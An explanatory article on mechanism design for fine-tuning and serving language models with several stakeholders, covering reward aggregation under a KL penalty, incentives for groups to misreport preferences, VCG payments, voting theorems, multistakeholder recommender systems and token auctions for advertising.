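# Mechanism design for fine-tuning and serving AI models with several stakeholders

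## Why several parties who shape one model may misreport what they want

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for joint decisions when participants have private preferences and may lie about them. It is usually applied to auctions, elections and the funding of public works. Since about 2023, researchers have also applied it to large language models, because several parties often have to share one model and seldom want quite the same thing from it. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of hospitals in one city with different specialisations, or departments of one company. These groups agree on most things and a separate model for each would cost too much, so a provider fine-tunes a single model on the preferences each group reports. The provider cannot check whether these reports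 are true, and a group may do better by misreporting.

### From preferences to a fine-tuned model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software samples one token (draws it at random according to those probabilities), appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a special end token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For much of the theory, we can therefore ignore tokens and treat a model as a list of possible replies to each prompt, each with a probability.

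A freshly trained model only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives two models the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplies the name and then rambles through unrelated facts, while Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences. Part of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first teach the model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model. By 2026 RLHF is only one part of a longer process that also includes training on problems with checkable answers, but most of the incentive problems arise in RLHF because it is the part built to take in people's preferences.

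A reward model is a function that gives each response a number for how much a party likes it. Few people could write such numbers down directly, so raters look at two replies and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry formula connects their choices to the hidden rewards $r$:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{\exp(r(y_1))}{\exp(r(y_1)) + \exp(r(y_2))}$$

The predicted choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With no gap, the rater picks either reply half the time; with a gap of 1 the better reply wins 73% of comparisons, and with a gap of 2 it wins 88%. Developers fit the reward model by finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the trained model. Comparisons alone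 therefore give the rewards no natural zero, which complicates adding up different people's rewards. Sun and colleagues fix a scale by requiring that no reward is negative and that each party's rewards either sum to 1 or have a maximum of 1.

The last step is a trade-off. Write $\pi$ for the new model's probabilities and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for those of the reference model, the model before the parties influence it. Training looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

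$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's replies. The second is the KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is zero when the two models' output distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The constant $\lambda$, which most papers on fine-tuning write as $\beta$, sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on replies like those it was fitted to, and without the penalty the language model tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

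This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\lambda)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,\exp(r(y')/\lambda)$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives each reply its reference probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\lambda)$, divided by the total $Z$ so that the probabilities again sum to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a compact proof. The objective can be rearranged into $\lambda \log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

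*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory of the 2000s, and notes that researchers on language models largely rediscovered it. The formula describes the target of a training run, but the usual training algorithms optimise substitutes that only approximate this objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) acknowledges. A theorem about $\pi^*$ may therefore be somewhat inaccurate for the trained model.

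### Two groups, two answers

With several parties, the provider replaces the single reward with a weighted sum. If party $i$ has reward $r_i$ and weight $w_i$ (for example, the number of people in a group), the total reward of a reply $y$ is $\sum_i w_i r_i(y)$, and the same closed form holds with this total in the exponent. The average of this total over the model's replies is called the social welfare, and it equals the weighted sum of the parties' expected rewards.

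The simplest case of disagreement has two groups and two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each answer a probability of 50%, and $\lambda = 1$. Group 1's rewards for A and B are (1, 0), and group 2's are (0, 1). Each group has a true weight of 1. When both report honestly, A and B each have a total reward of 1, so the two factors cancel and the model stays at 50/50.

Suppose group 1 claims twice its real weight. The total for A is now 2 and the total for B is 1, and the probability of A becomes

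$$\frac{0.5\,e^{2}}{0.5\,e^{2} + 0.5\,e^{1}} \approx 0.73$$

| Weight group 1 claims | Weight group 2 claims | Total reward of A | Total reward of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% |

Exaggerating raises group 1's expected reward from 0.50 to 0.73 and lowers group 2's to 0.27. Group 1 has a reason to exaggerate because it pays nothing to do so. The lie leaves the sum of the two rewards at 1 but moves the model away from the reference. The KL penalty for that move is about 0.11, so the provider's true objective drops from 1 to 0.89.

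Group 2 can do the same. If both double their claims, the model is back at 50/50, and each then has a reason to triple. Sun and colleagues assume a publicly known upper limit on group size, so both groups end up claiming the limit. This gives the same result as honest reporting here only because the groups really are equal. If group 1 truly had twice the weight, honest reports would put A at 73%, but both groups would still claim the limit, which would leave A at 50% and tell the provider nothing about the true weights.

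Checking headcounts would stop groups from lying about their size, but not about their rewards. Suppose a group with milder tastes values A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, and faces group 2 with its (0, 1). Honest reports give A a probability of 35% and the mild group an expected reward of 0.44. If the mild group reports (1, 0) instead, A goes back to 50% and the group's true expected reward rises to 0.50. Sun and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a provider that charges nothing. If the fine-tuned model always gives every reply some probability, a group that values at least two replies differently and puts at least a little value on every reply can gain by understating the value of the reply it likes least, whatever the others report. A group that already values its worst reply at zero cannot do this. For such groups they prove a weaker result. Under smoothness conditions on the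 penalty, some misreport beats honesty unless a certain set of derivatives all equal zero, which they argue would be a rare coincidence.

The influence described so far is on training, which produces one model for everyone. The groups settle their disagreement once, and every later user gets the 73%, including users who belong to neither group. Parties can also influence serving, one reply at a time, without changing the model. They usually do this through the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the conversation; Lambert gives the example of a chatbot that must answer in the style of a pirate. Providers already rank their own instructions above their customers'. A provider could also collect bids or reported rewards when a query arrives and adjust that reply accordingly. The formula above would describe the result, with the deployed model as the reference.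 At serving time, the interested parties can change with each query, and a bad outcome affects one reply rather than everyone who uses the model.

### Mechanisms, and what a price can do

A mechanism is a rule, announced in advance, that turns the parties' reports into a model or an output and, where money changes hands, into payments. For fine-tuning it has two parts: a training rule, which turns reports into a fine-tuned model, and a payment rule, which sets what each party pays or receives. The standard way to describe what the parties care about is quasi-linear utility. If party $i$ gets value $v_i$ from the outcome and pays $p_i$, its utility is

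$$u_i = v_i(\text{outcome}) - p_i$$

This assumes that each party can put a price on every outcome, and that each extra pound it pays is equally bad for it, however much it has already paid.

A mechanism is strategyproof if no party can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The literature also calls this dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC). Under such a mechanism, a party doesn't need to guess or find out what its rivals will do. A mechanism is individually rational if an honest party never ends up with negative utility.

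The revelation principle is the standard reason for studying only mechanisms that ask for preferences directly and make honesty the best answer. Nisan explains it in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*. Suppose a complicated procedure, such as one with rounds of bidding and bluffing, reaches a given result because each player has a best strategy regardless of what the others do. The designer can then build a simple procedure that asks each player for their true preferences and plays that strategy on their behalf. The result and the payments are the same, and nobody has a reason to lie.

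The simplest strategyproof mechanism with money is the second-price auction, which William Vickrey devised. Three people value a painting at 10, 8 and 5, and the seller wants it to go to the person who values it most. If the seller gives it free to whoever claims the highest value, everyone exaggerates, as group 1 did with its weight. If the winner pays their own bid, the first person has a reason to bid less than 10, and how much less depends on a guess about the other bids. In Vickrey's auction the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the first person gets the painting for 8 and gains 2.

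No bidder here can do better than to bid what the painting is worth to him, because his bid affects whether he wins but not what he pays if he does. A winner who changes his bid still pays 8 as long as he wins, and if he bids under 8 he loses a painting he would have bought at a profit. A loser who raises his bid enough to win must pay more than the painting is worth to him. The second person, for example, would pay 10 for something he values at 8.

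Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to any joint decision, and the VCG payment is named after them. The mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total reported value, then charges each party the loss its participation causes everyone else. Nisan applies this to public projects such as a bridge. Suppose the bridge costs 100 and three citizens value it at 60, 50 and 20. The total is 130, more than the cost, so the government builds it.

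Without the first citizen, the total would be 70 and the bridge would not be built. Her presence therefore commits everyone else, including the treasury, to spending 100 on something worth 70 to them, and she pays the difference of 30. The second citizen pays 20 by the same calculation. The third pays nothing, because the bridge would be built without him. Suppose the first citizen's true value were 25. Honest reports would total 95 and the bridge would not be built. She could still get it built by claiming 60, but she would pay 30 for something worth 25 to her.

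Under VCG, a party's utility equals its own value plus everyone else's, minus the best total the others could have had without it. The party's report cannot change that last term. The rest is the total value of the outcome, which the mechanism maximises when it has true reports, so the party cannot gain by lying. If no outcome has negative value for anyone, the mechanism is also individually rational. However, the payments may not cover the cost. The citizens pay 50 towards a bridge that costs 100, and Nisan shows that a shortfall of this kind is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues apply the VCG payment to fine-tuning, with an adjustment for the KL penalty.

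### Without money

Often the parties cannot or should not pay, so they have only their votes. A voter who prefers a to b and b to c, and who sees that a has no chance, does well to vote for b. The central result, proved by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite in the 1970s, is that changing the voting rule does not generally remove this incentive to misreport. Their theorem covers rules that pick a single winner without using chance, let voters rank the alternatives in any order, and allow each of at least three alternatives to win under some set of votes. The only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorships, in which one voter's favourite always wins, however the others vote.

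A majority vote between two alternatives is strategyproof, so neither group would gain by misreporting if the provider held a vote between A and B and trained the model to always give the winning answer. The training rule above instead picks one of infinitely many mixtures between all A and all B, so a group can shift the mixture in its favor by misreporting. Asking for scores instead of rankings does not by itself prevent this, since the two groups already reported scores.

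The same problem arises for developers who have never thought about voting. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review work showing that standard preference training implicitly applies a voting rule when it pools raters who disagree. The most notable such rule is the Borda count, in which an alternative earns more points the higher each voter ranks it. The Borda count is not a dictatorship, so with three or more alternatives the theorem applies, and some voter will sometimes gain by voting insincerely.

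There are two usual ways around the theorem. The first is to charge parties money for influence, which gives them a reason not to overstate their preferences. The second is to restrict the preferences that parties may have. If the parties are choosing how long replies should be, and each has one favourite length and likes a reply less the further it is from that length, then taking the median of the reported favourites is strategyproof. A party that wants replies shorter than the median can change the result only by reporting a length above the median, which would make replies longer.

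## Recommender systems that answer to users, sellers and the platform

A recommender system chooses which films, products or posts to show a person, and in what order. Researchers working on these systems had to handle several parties wanting different things from one output some years before language models raised the same problem. The first academic recommenders suggested newsgroup posts, music and restaurants but were not involved in sales, so researchers judged them by how well they predicted a user's taste. Commercial systems had other aims too, such as promoting the goods with the best margins, which shops often did by applying separate "business rules" on top of the predictions. *Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019) describes this gap between research and practice and the field that developed to close it, multistakeholder recommendation.

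Every recommender scores each item for each user and sorts the items by score. In a purely user-oriented system, an item that the user likes more never scores below one she likes less. By definition, a multistakeholder system's score also includes the interests of other parties, so this ordering is not guaranteed.

### One score for three sides

Burke (2017), in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, sorts the parties into consumers, who receive the recommendations, providers, who supply the items, and the system, meaning the platform that brings the two together. A provider in this sense is a seller or a creator, not the company that trains a model. Each side gets its own utility when the platform recommends an item $i$: $u_C(i)$ is how much the user likes the item, $u_P(i)$ is what its seller gains, and $u_S(i)$ is what the platform gains, for example a commission. The simplest way to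 combine them is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(i) = w_C\,u_C(i) + w_P\,u_P(i) + w_S\,u_S(i)$$

*Recommendation Fairness* (2021) describes linear weighting as the usual way to combine measures of fairness to several sides.

Suppose a traveller searches for a hotel and the platform has three to offer. Hotel A suits her best but is nearly full, so it gains little from another booking. Hotel C, a new guesthouse, suits her less but badly needs guests and pays the platform a higher commission.

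| Hotel | User's utility (weight 1) | Seller's utility (weight varies) | Platform's utility (weight 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The order depends on how much weight the platform gives to sellers:

| Seller's weight | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 | A, B, C |
| 0.4 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.96 | B, A, C |
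| 0.6 | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.14 | B, C, A |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 1.50 | C, B, A |

The first change makes the traveller only slightly worse off, because B is almost as good for her as A. At a weight of 1, the hotel at the top of the list is worth less than half as much to her as the best one.

If hotels reported their own gains, they would have the same reason to exaggerate as the two groups who share a fine-tuned model. With a seller's weight of 0.4, hotel A could claim a gain of 0.3 instead of 0.1, which would raise its score to 1.12 and put it ahead of B in first place. In practice, platforms seldom ask sellers to report their gains. Platforms that do model the seller's side tend to use sales or views as a stand-in for utility.

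The platform chooses the weights. Burke says that the goal is ultimately to maximise the system owner's utility. Users and sellers matter because the platform needs both, and either side can leave for a competitor.

### Fixed weights and constraints

Abdollahpouri and colleagues report a test of fixed weights on data from the travel site Expedia, which earns a different commission from each hotel. The algorithm gives each hotel the score

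$$\log u + \alpha \log p + \beta \log(m/p)$$

where $u$ is the predicted probability that the hotel is relevant to the traveller, $p$ is the price of the room and $m$ is the platform's margin in money, so that $m/p$ is its percentage commission. The price stands in for the hotel's interest. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 1 the price cancels out, and the score is just the logarithm of the margin the platform can expect. This sounds like the obvious thing to maximise. However, predicted booking probabilities are less reliable than a predicted order, and a high price itself puts buyers off.

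The designers therefore fixed $\alpha$ and had the algorithm learn $\beta$, with a penalty for moving away from the ranking by relevance alone, much as a KL penalty keeps a fine-tuned language model close to the original model. The penalty uses Kendall's tau, which takes the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. In the hotel example, moving from A, B, C to B, A, C gives a tau of 1/3, and a full reversal gives −1.

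On hotel searches from 2016, this method and an older hand-built one that Expedia had tuned in live tests both raised the commission measure by 16.7% over a ranking by relevance alone. The new method lost 5.9% on relevance, compared with 8.7% for the older one. The researchers measured relevance by how near the top of the ranking the hotels that people clicked or booked appeared. Scores on past searches do not account for travellers who would stop trusting the site. Abdollahpouri and colleagues cite a field test with e-mail newsletters that found higher revenue without a significant loss of satisfaction, but few studies have looked at longer-term effects.

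A platform can also set a minimum predicted rating instead of a weight. Abdollahpouri and colleagues describe a simulation in which researchers assigned invented profits, averaging $2 per film, to the films in MovieLens, a public set of ratings. The program then moved the most profitable films to the top of each list if their predicted rating was above 4.5 out of 5. Average profit per user rose from just over $2 to over $3, with little loss of accuracy.

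The first version assumed that users always take one of the recommended films. In a second version, they could buy nothing. A film with a predicted rating of 5 sold 10% of the time, one at 4.5 about 4.7% of the time, and one at 4 about 2.2% of the time. A $4 film rated 4 therefore brings in 9 cents on average, while a $2 film rated 5 brings in 20 cents. The most profitable floor was again about 4.5, but it protects users only to the extent that they would otherwise refuse to buy.

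### Fairness agents that vote

Burke and several co-authors later built SCRUF-D, a system in which software "fairness agents" vote on the ranking. Each agent represents a different fairness concern and has a measure of how fairly recent recommendations have treated its group, a measure of how well the group suits the current user, and a ranking of the items. When a user arrives, an allocation rule selects which agents take part, and a choice rule merges their rankings with that of an ordinary recommender.

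Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation*, tested the system on films and small loans, with three agents each. The loan data covered 4,005 lenders. One agent's goal was to place loans above $5,000 near the top of lists, another's was equal treatment for countries that usually get little funding, and the third's was for 20% of all recommended loans to come from neglected sectors.

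They compared three allocation rules. "Least Fair" always selects the agent whose group has fared worst, regardless of the user. "Lottery" draws one agent, with odds proportional to its unfairness (1 minus its fairness score) times the square of its fit with the user. An agent with a fairness of 0.5 and a fit of 0.6 scores 0.18, and one with a fairness of 0.8 and a fit of 0.9 scores 0.16, so a lottery between them picks the first about 53% of the time. "Weighted" selects every agent below its target and uses the lottery odds as weights.

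The choice rules included the Borda count, with the recommender's own ballot weighted at 1.5 times the agents' share, and "Rescoring", which adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the items an agent protects. Rescoring did best. On the loan data, it reached more than 0.9 on a combined fairness scale from 0 to 1 without a noticeable loss of accuracy. Borda kept accuracy slightly higher but improved fairness the least, and the Least Fair rule gave fair but inaccurate recommendations. Lottery and Weighted gave similar results on the loan data, but on the film data Lottery reduced accuracy more than Weighted did.

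Rescoring is itself a weighted sum, so the best way to merge the rankings was close to the simple formula. The system also adjusts the weights, giving a group that has recently done badly more influence until it reaches its target.

The researchers wrote the agents in this experiment, so nobody could misreport a target. If each agent represented a real organisation, that organisation could gain by overstating its target. SCRUF-D computes the third loan agent's fairness as the group's share of recommendations divided by the share it wants. A group that wants 20% and has 20% scores 1 and drops out of the allocation. If it claims to want 40%, it scores 0.5 and keeps receiving influence. Aird and colleagues don't examine this, but they do say that their fairness measures are somewhat arbitrary and that they have not yet fully consulted the groups concerned.

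Work on that consultation has begun. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) describes research at Kiva, a nonprofit through which 2.1 million people have made small loans, and where interpretations of fairness in recommendation vary. For now, the research aims to produce a dashboard that helps people at Kiva discuss fairness, rather than an automatic vote. The effort of setting up the agents is another obstacle. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) leaves SCRUF-D out of its comparisons because SCRUF-D would need separate utility functions and calibration for each of the paper's four datasets.

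### Paid placement

Sellers can also bid for position. Burke proposed having them bid with artificial credits as a way to treat them fairly. The recommender first finds items that suit the user, and the sellers of those items then compete for the recommendation in a second-price auction. The platform gives half of all credits to a protected group of sellers and half to the rest. With 1,000 credits, 10 protected sellers and 90 others, each protected seller gets 50 credits and each of the others gets about 5.6.

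Vickrey's argument for honest bidding does not directly apply, because it assumes that bidders can use unspent money elsewhere. Credits that can buy only recommendations are worthless at the end of the period. Burke suggests that a seller should bid in proportion to its remaining budget and the quality of the match, and bid less when many opportunities are still to come. This is a sensible way to spend an allowance, but the platform cannot tell from such a bid what a recommendation is worth to the seller.

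Commercial platforms use real money and usually keep paid and unpaid results apart. According to *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), Amazon orders sponsored listings by both advertisers' bids and ad relevance. Amazon labels these listings "Sponsored", and the same product can also appear among the unpaid results.

*Merging Mechanisms for Ads and Organic Items in E-commerce Platforms* (2025) models a single page on which the platform can show each product as either an ad or an ordinary result. Users click on a product less often when it is shown as an ad, and they usually get less value from seeing it, never more. The platform earns money only from clicks on ads, but it aims for both revenue and a good user experience. Unpaid results matter to the platform because they keep users coming back, as *A Joint Auction Framework with Externalities and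 Adaptation* (2025) points out. Even where sellers pay, users don't bid, so the platform decides how much weight to give their interests.

### Creators who adapt to the ranking

Sellers with no vote and no budget can still affect what a platform offers by changing what they make. *Fairness for niche users and providers* (2025) cites interviews and similar studies in which creators say they prioritise what they believe the algorithm favours over what they wanted to make. This differs from misreporting a preference because the creator actually makes something different.

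Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, study this as an "exposure game". The recommender represents each user $c$ and each item $s_i$ as a list of numbers, and predicts how much the user will like the item from their inner product $\langle c, s_i \rangle$, which is large when the two lists point in the same direction. The probability that user $c$ sees item $i$ is

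$$p_i(c) = \frac{\exp(\langle c, s_i \rangle / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\langle c, s_j \rangle / \tau)}$$

Each creator places an item to maximize its average exposure. When $\tau$ is near zero, the best-matching item gets nearly all the attention. A larger $\tau$ spreads attention out, as happens when a platform explores by showing people items it is unsure about to learn more.

More exploration discourages unusual content in this model, though one might expect it to help. Suppose there are two equally large audiences, one for comedy and one for history. Two creators make pure comedy and two make pure history, so each gets 25% of the exposure. One comedy creator considers switching to a blend, which would match both audiences at 0.71 instead of matching the comedy audience at 1 and the history audience at 0. With little exploration ($\tau = 0.1$), the switch cuts that creator's exposure to about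 4%, because each audience has a specialist it likes better. With more exploration ($\tau = 1$), the switch raises it to 27%, because a specialist's advantage with its own audience no longer makes up for its weakness with the other.

Hron and colleagues prove that once the exploration level $\tau$ is large enough, creators who all make content for the average user are close to an equilibrium, meaning none can gain more than a very small amount by changing. With less exploration, there may be no stable outcome in which each creator settles on one item. In simulations with 10 or 100 creators, using recommenders fitted to MovieLens and LastFM music data, the creators had already clustered together by $\tau = 1$.

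These results come from simulations, which assume that creators know everything about the users and the algorithm, can place an item exactly where they like, and are all equally skilled. Hron and colleagues could not check the results against a real platform because the companies keep that data private. The general claim that creators adapt has wider support. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) reviews work in which creators move towards emotional or sensational formats that draw engagement, and in which popular creators gain further at the expense of newcomers.

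### The case for mechanism design

Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, argue that a platform must account for such behaviour even if it cares only about its users. In their main example, two creators serve eight users. Five users are closer in taste to the first creator and three to the second, and a creator who attracts fewer than four users in a period leaves. An ordinary recommender matches every user with their favourite creator, so the second creator leaves and three users are left with content they don't much like. One of the first creator's five users likes both creators almost equally, and a better recommender sends that user to the second creator, so both creators stay with four users each.

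Suppose, for illustration, that the indifferent user gets 7 from the first creator and 6 from the second, and that everyone else gets 10 from their favourite and 3 from the other. Giving everyone their favourite yields a total of 77 in the first period and 56 in every later one. Moving the indifferent user to the second creator yields 76 in every period.

Unlike the platform in the example, real platforms don't know everyone's tastes or the creators' reasons for staying, so Boutilier and colleagues turn to mechanism design. It lets them state the trade-off between parties explicitly, as a social choice function, and ask what each party will do under a given rule. They point to online advertising as the one area where platforms have applied the theory with great success. Money gives advertisers a common scale, so the auctioneer can compare their gains directly. Even in advertising, the models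 mostly predict what users will click on rather than what is good for them.

Boutilier and colleagues think that asking everyone for their preferences, as the revelation principle suggests, is unworkable in a recommender. There are too many items, people describe their own tastes badly, and some tastes form only as people use the system. The platform therefore has to learn from behaviour, which can be strategic. They expect strategic behaviour mainly from sellers and creators. For example, a creator whom the platform urges to fill a gap in the market may refuse in the hope that a rival will fill it instead. They expect much less strategic behaviour from users, an assumption that researchers have tested in experiments since 2024.

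Their paper sets out a research programme but contains no tested mechanism. Later work has developed theory for part of the programme. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, Chen, Li and Preuss (2026) find that the best algorithm for an advertising-funded platform shows people some content that is not worth their time, because the exposure encourages its creators to produce more. The logic resembles that of the example with eight users, but the platform's goal here is advertising revenue, and the allocation differs from the one that would be best for viewers.

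### What changes when the output is shared

The weighted score applies to language models almost unchanged, and the incentive to exaggerate remains. Hron's exposure formula is the closed-form solution for fine-tuning, with $\tau$ in place of $\lambda$, the match between user and item in place of the reward, and a reference model that gives every item the same probability.

The usual compromises are harder to apply when a model writes a single recommendation. A page of ten results can put the traveller's favourite hotel first, the new guesthouse second and a labelled ad third, and she loses little by scrolling past the ones she doesn't want. A written reply can mention all three, but if it recommends only one, the other two lose out. A model can alternate between answers over many conversations, much as SCRUF-D's lottery alternates between agents, but each person still gets only one answer.

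Rankings can also differ from user to user. In the eight-user example, the platform could change what one person sees without changing what the other seven see. A fine-tuned model, however, is the same for everyone. If hospitals want different formats for their notes, separate system prompts may be enough, but this doesn't work when the parties disagree about what the model should tell the general public.

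Mechanism design is easier for language models than for recommenders because fewer parties have to report their preferences. Boutilier and colleagues ruled out direct reports because a recommender has millions of users and items. When a handful of organisations share a language model, each can supply a reward model, and providers already collect preferences in roughly this form. Strategyproof payments and voting rules need such reports, so they suit fine-tuning better than recommendation.

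Selling influence over generated text is harder than selling paid placement. With paid placement, a platform can sell a position, label it as an ad and charge when someone clicks. In generated text, an advertiser's influence may be just a slightly warmer adjective, which gives the platform no separate position to sell or click to count. Anyone designing an auction for this influence first has to decide what bidders are buying, which could be a single token or a whole reply.

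## Bidding for influence over each token, from 2023

In the token auction, parties bid for influence over each token of a text as it is written. Duetting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, mainly for advertising in a space that a website or chatbot clearly marks as commercial. The simplest auction would let the highest bidder write whatever it likes there, but language models can also combine messages. In their example, a model wrote one ad for the fictitious Stingray Resort, one for the fictitious Maui Airlines, and a joint ad in which the reader flies with the airline and stays at the resort. The token auction lets both advertisers pay towards such a text, and their bids determine how prominent each one is. Duetting and Zuo (2025) mention another use in *Mechanism design for large language models*, in which a company's stakeholders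 write a joint report.

### How the auction runs

Each party submits a bid, which is a single number, and gives the mechanism access to a language model that writes the way the party wants. At every step, the mechanism feeds the text so far to all the models and collects their next-token distributions. An aggregation rule mixes these into one distribution, with more weight on the models of higher bidders. The mechanism samples a token from the mixture, calculates what each party owes for it, appends it to the text and repeats.

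Duetting and Zuo give an example with three parties and the text "Mechanism Design for". The first party's model continues with "Large" 80% of the time and "Generative" 20% of the time, the second always with "Large" and the third always with "Generative". The parties bid 1, 2 and 2, respectively. If the rule averages the models' probabilities, weighted by bid, the probability of "Large" is (0.8 + 2 + 0)/5, or 56%.

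The parties never state what an outcome is worth to them, so the mechanism cannot charge VCG payments. Each party's language model gives probabilities for the next token, which show the distribution the party most prefers but not how much it values that distribution or any other. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues argue in their 2025 summary, *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models (Extended Abstract)*, that asking for values would be unrealistic. In an ordinary auction a bidder values one item or a few, but here each party would have to value every possible distribution over a whole vocabulary.

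### Comparing mixtures without values

Suppose there are two possible tokens, and a party's model gives them probabilities p = (0.6, 0.4). The mixture (0.5, 0.5) is closer to p than (0.8, 0.2) is, but (0.8, 0.2) gives more weight to the token the party prefers. Duetting and colleagues do not rank these two mixtures. They do rank (0.7, 0.3) above (0.8, 0.2), because both depart from p in the same direction and (0.7, 0.3) departs less.

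They call this ranking robust preferences. A party with preferred distribution $p$ prefers mixture $q$ to mixture $q'$ if two conditions hold for every token $t$:

$$|q(t) - p(t)| \le |q'(t) - p(t)| \quad \text{and} \quad (q(t) - p(t))(q'(t) - p(t)) \ge 0$$

The first condition means that $q$ is at least as close to the party's wish on every token. The second means that the two mixtures are never on opposite sides of that wish. The ordering is partial because it leaves many pairs of mixtures unranked.

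Duetting and colleagues then ask for two properties they consider minimal. Payment monotonicity means that a party pays at least as much under one bid as under another if and only if it likes the resulting mixture at least as much. Without it, a party could change its bid to get a better mixture for less money. Consistent aggregation means that if one bid gets a party a better mixture than another bid does against some set of rival bids, it never gets a worse mixture than that other bid against any other set.

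Together these properties amount to a simpler requirement, called monotonicity, that a higher bid always gives the party a mixture it likes at least as much. The reason is that, with the rivals' bids fixed, any two payments can be compared as numbers, so payment monotonicity requires the mixtures that come with them to be comparable too. This excludes, for example, a rule under which the party above gets (0.5, 0.5) for one bid and (0.8, 0.2) for another. The party must therefore be able to rank all the mixtures it can obtain from worst to best.

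Consistency also requires the party's bids to keep the same order along this line whatever the rivals do. The designer can then relabel the bids so that better ones have higher numbers, which makes the rule monotone. Relabelling leaves the texts and payments unchanged, much as in the revelation principle. The proof restricts bids to rational numbers because the relabelling can fail for arbitrary real numbers. Conversely, every monotone rule is consistent, and some payment rule makes it payment-monotone.

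### Two ways to mix

To find concrete rules, Duetting and colleagues measure how far the mixture is from each party's distribution, weight each distance by the party's bid, and minimise the total. They measure distance by KL divergence, which gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. Write $B$ for the sum of the bids. With the party's distribution first, the total is

$$\sum_i b_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, q) = B\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, q) + \text{constant}, \qquad \bar p(t) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i b_i\,p_i(t)$$

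The constant does not depend on $q$, so the best mixture is the bid-weighted average $\bar p$, which is the linear rule. Developers use this direction of the divergence in pre-training, and the linear rule gives the distribution a model would learn from the parties' data pooled in proportion to their bids.

With the mixture first, as in the KL penalty used in fine-tuning, the total is

$$\sum_i b_i\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_i) = B\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \bar q) + \text{constant}, \qquad \bar q(t) = \frac{1}{C}\prod_i p_i(t)^{b_i/B}$$

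where $C$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the log-linear rule, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities. If every party has fine-tuned the same reference model on its own reward $r_i$, then $\bar q$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(\sum_i b_i r_i / B\lambda)$. This is the closed form for fine-tuning on several rewards, with each party's share of the bids as its weight.

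The two rules often give similar numbers. Suppose party 1's model gives token A a probability of 0.8, party 2's model gives it 0.3, and the parties bid 2 and 1. The linear rule gives A a probability of (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.3)/3, or 63%, and the log-linear rule gives it 66%. The rules differ more when one party's model almost never uses a token. Under the log-linear rule, any party with a positive bid can veto a token by giving it a probability of zero.

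The linear rule is monotone because, as a party raises its bid, each token's probability moves in a straight line from the rivals' average towards the probability that party wants, and never passes it. The log-linear rule is monotone with two tokens, but not always with three. Duetting and colleagues show this with two parties that want (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Both want the first token half the time, but with equal bids the rule multiplies their probabilities, takes square roots and rescales, which gives (5/9, 2/9, 2/9).

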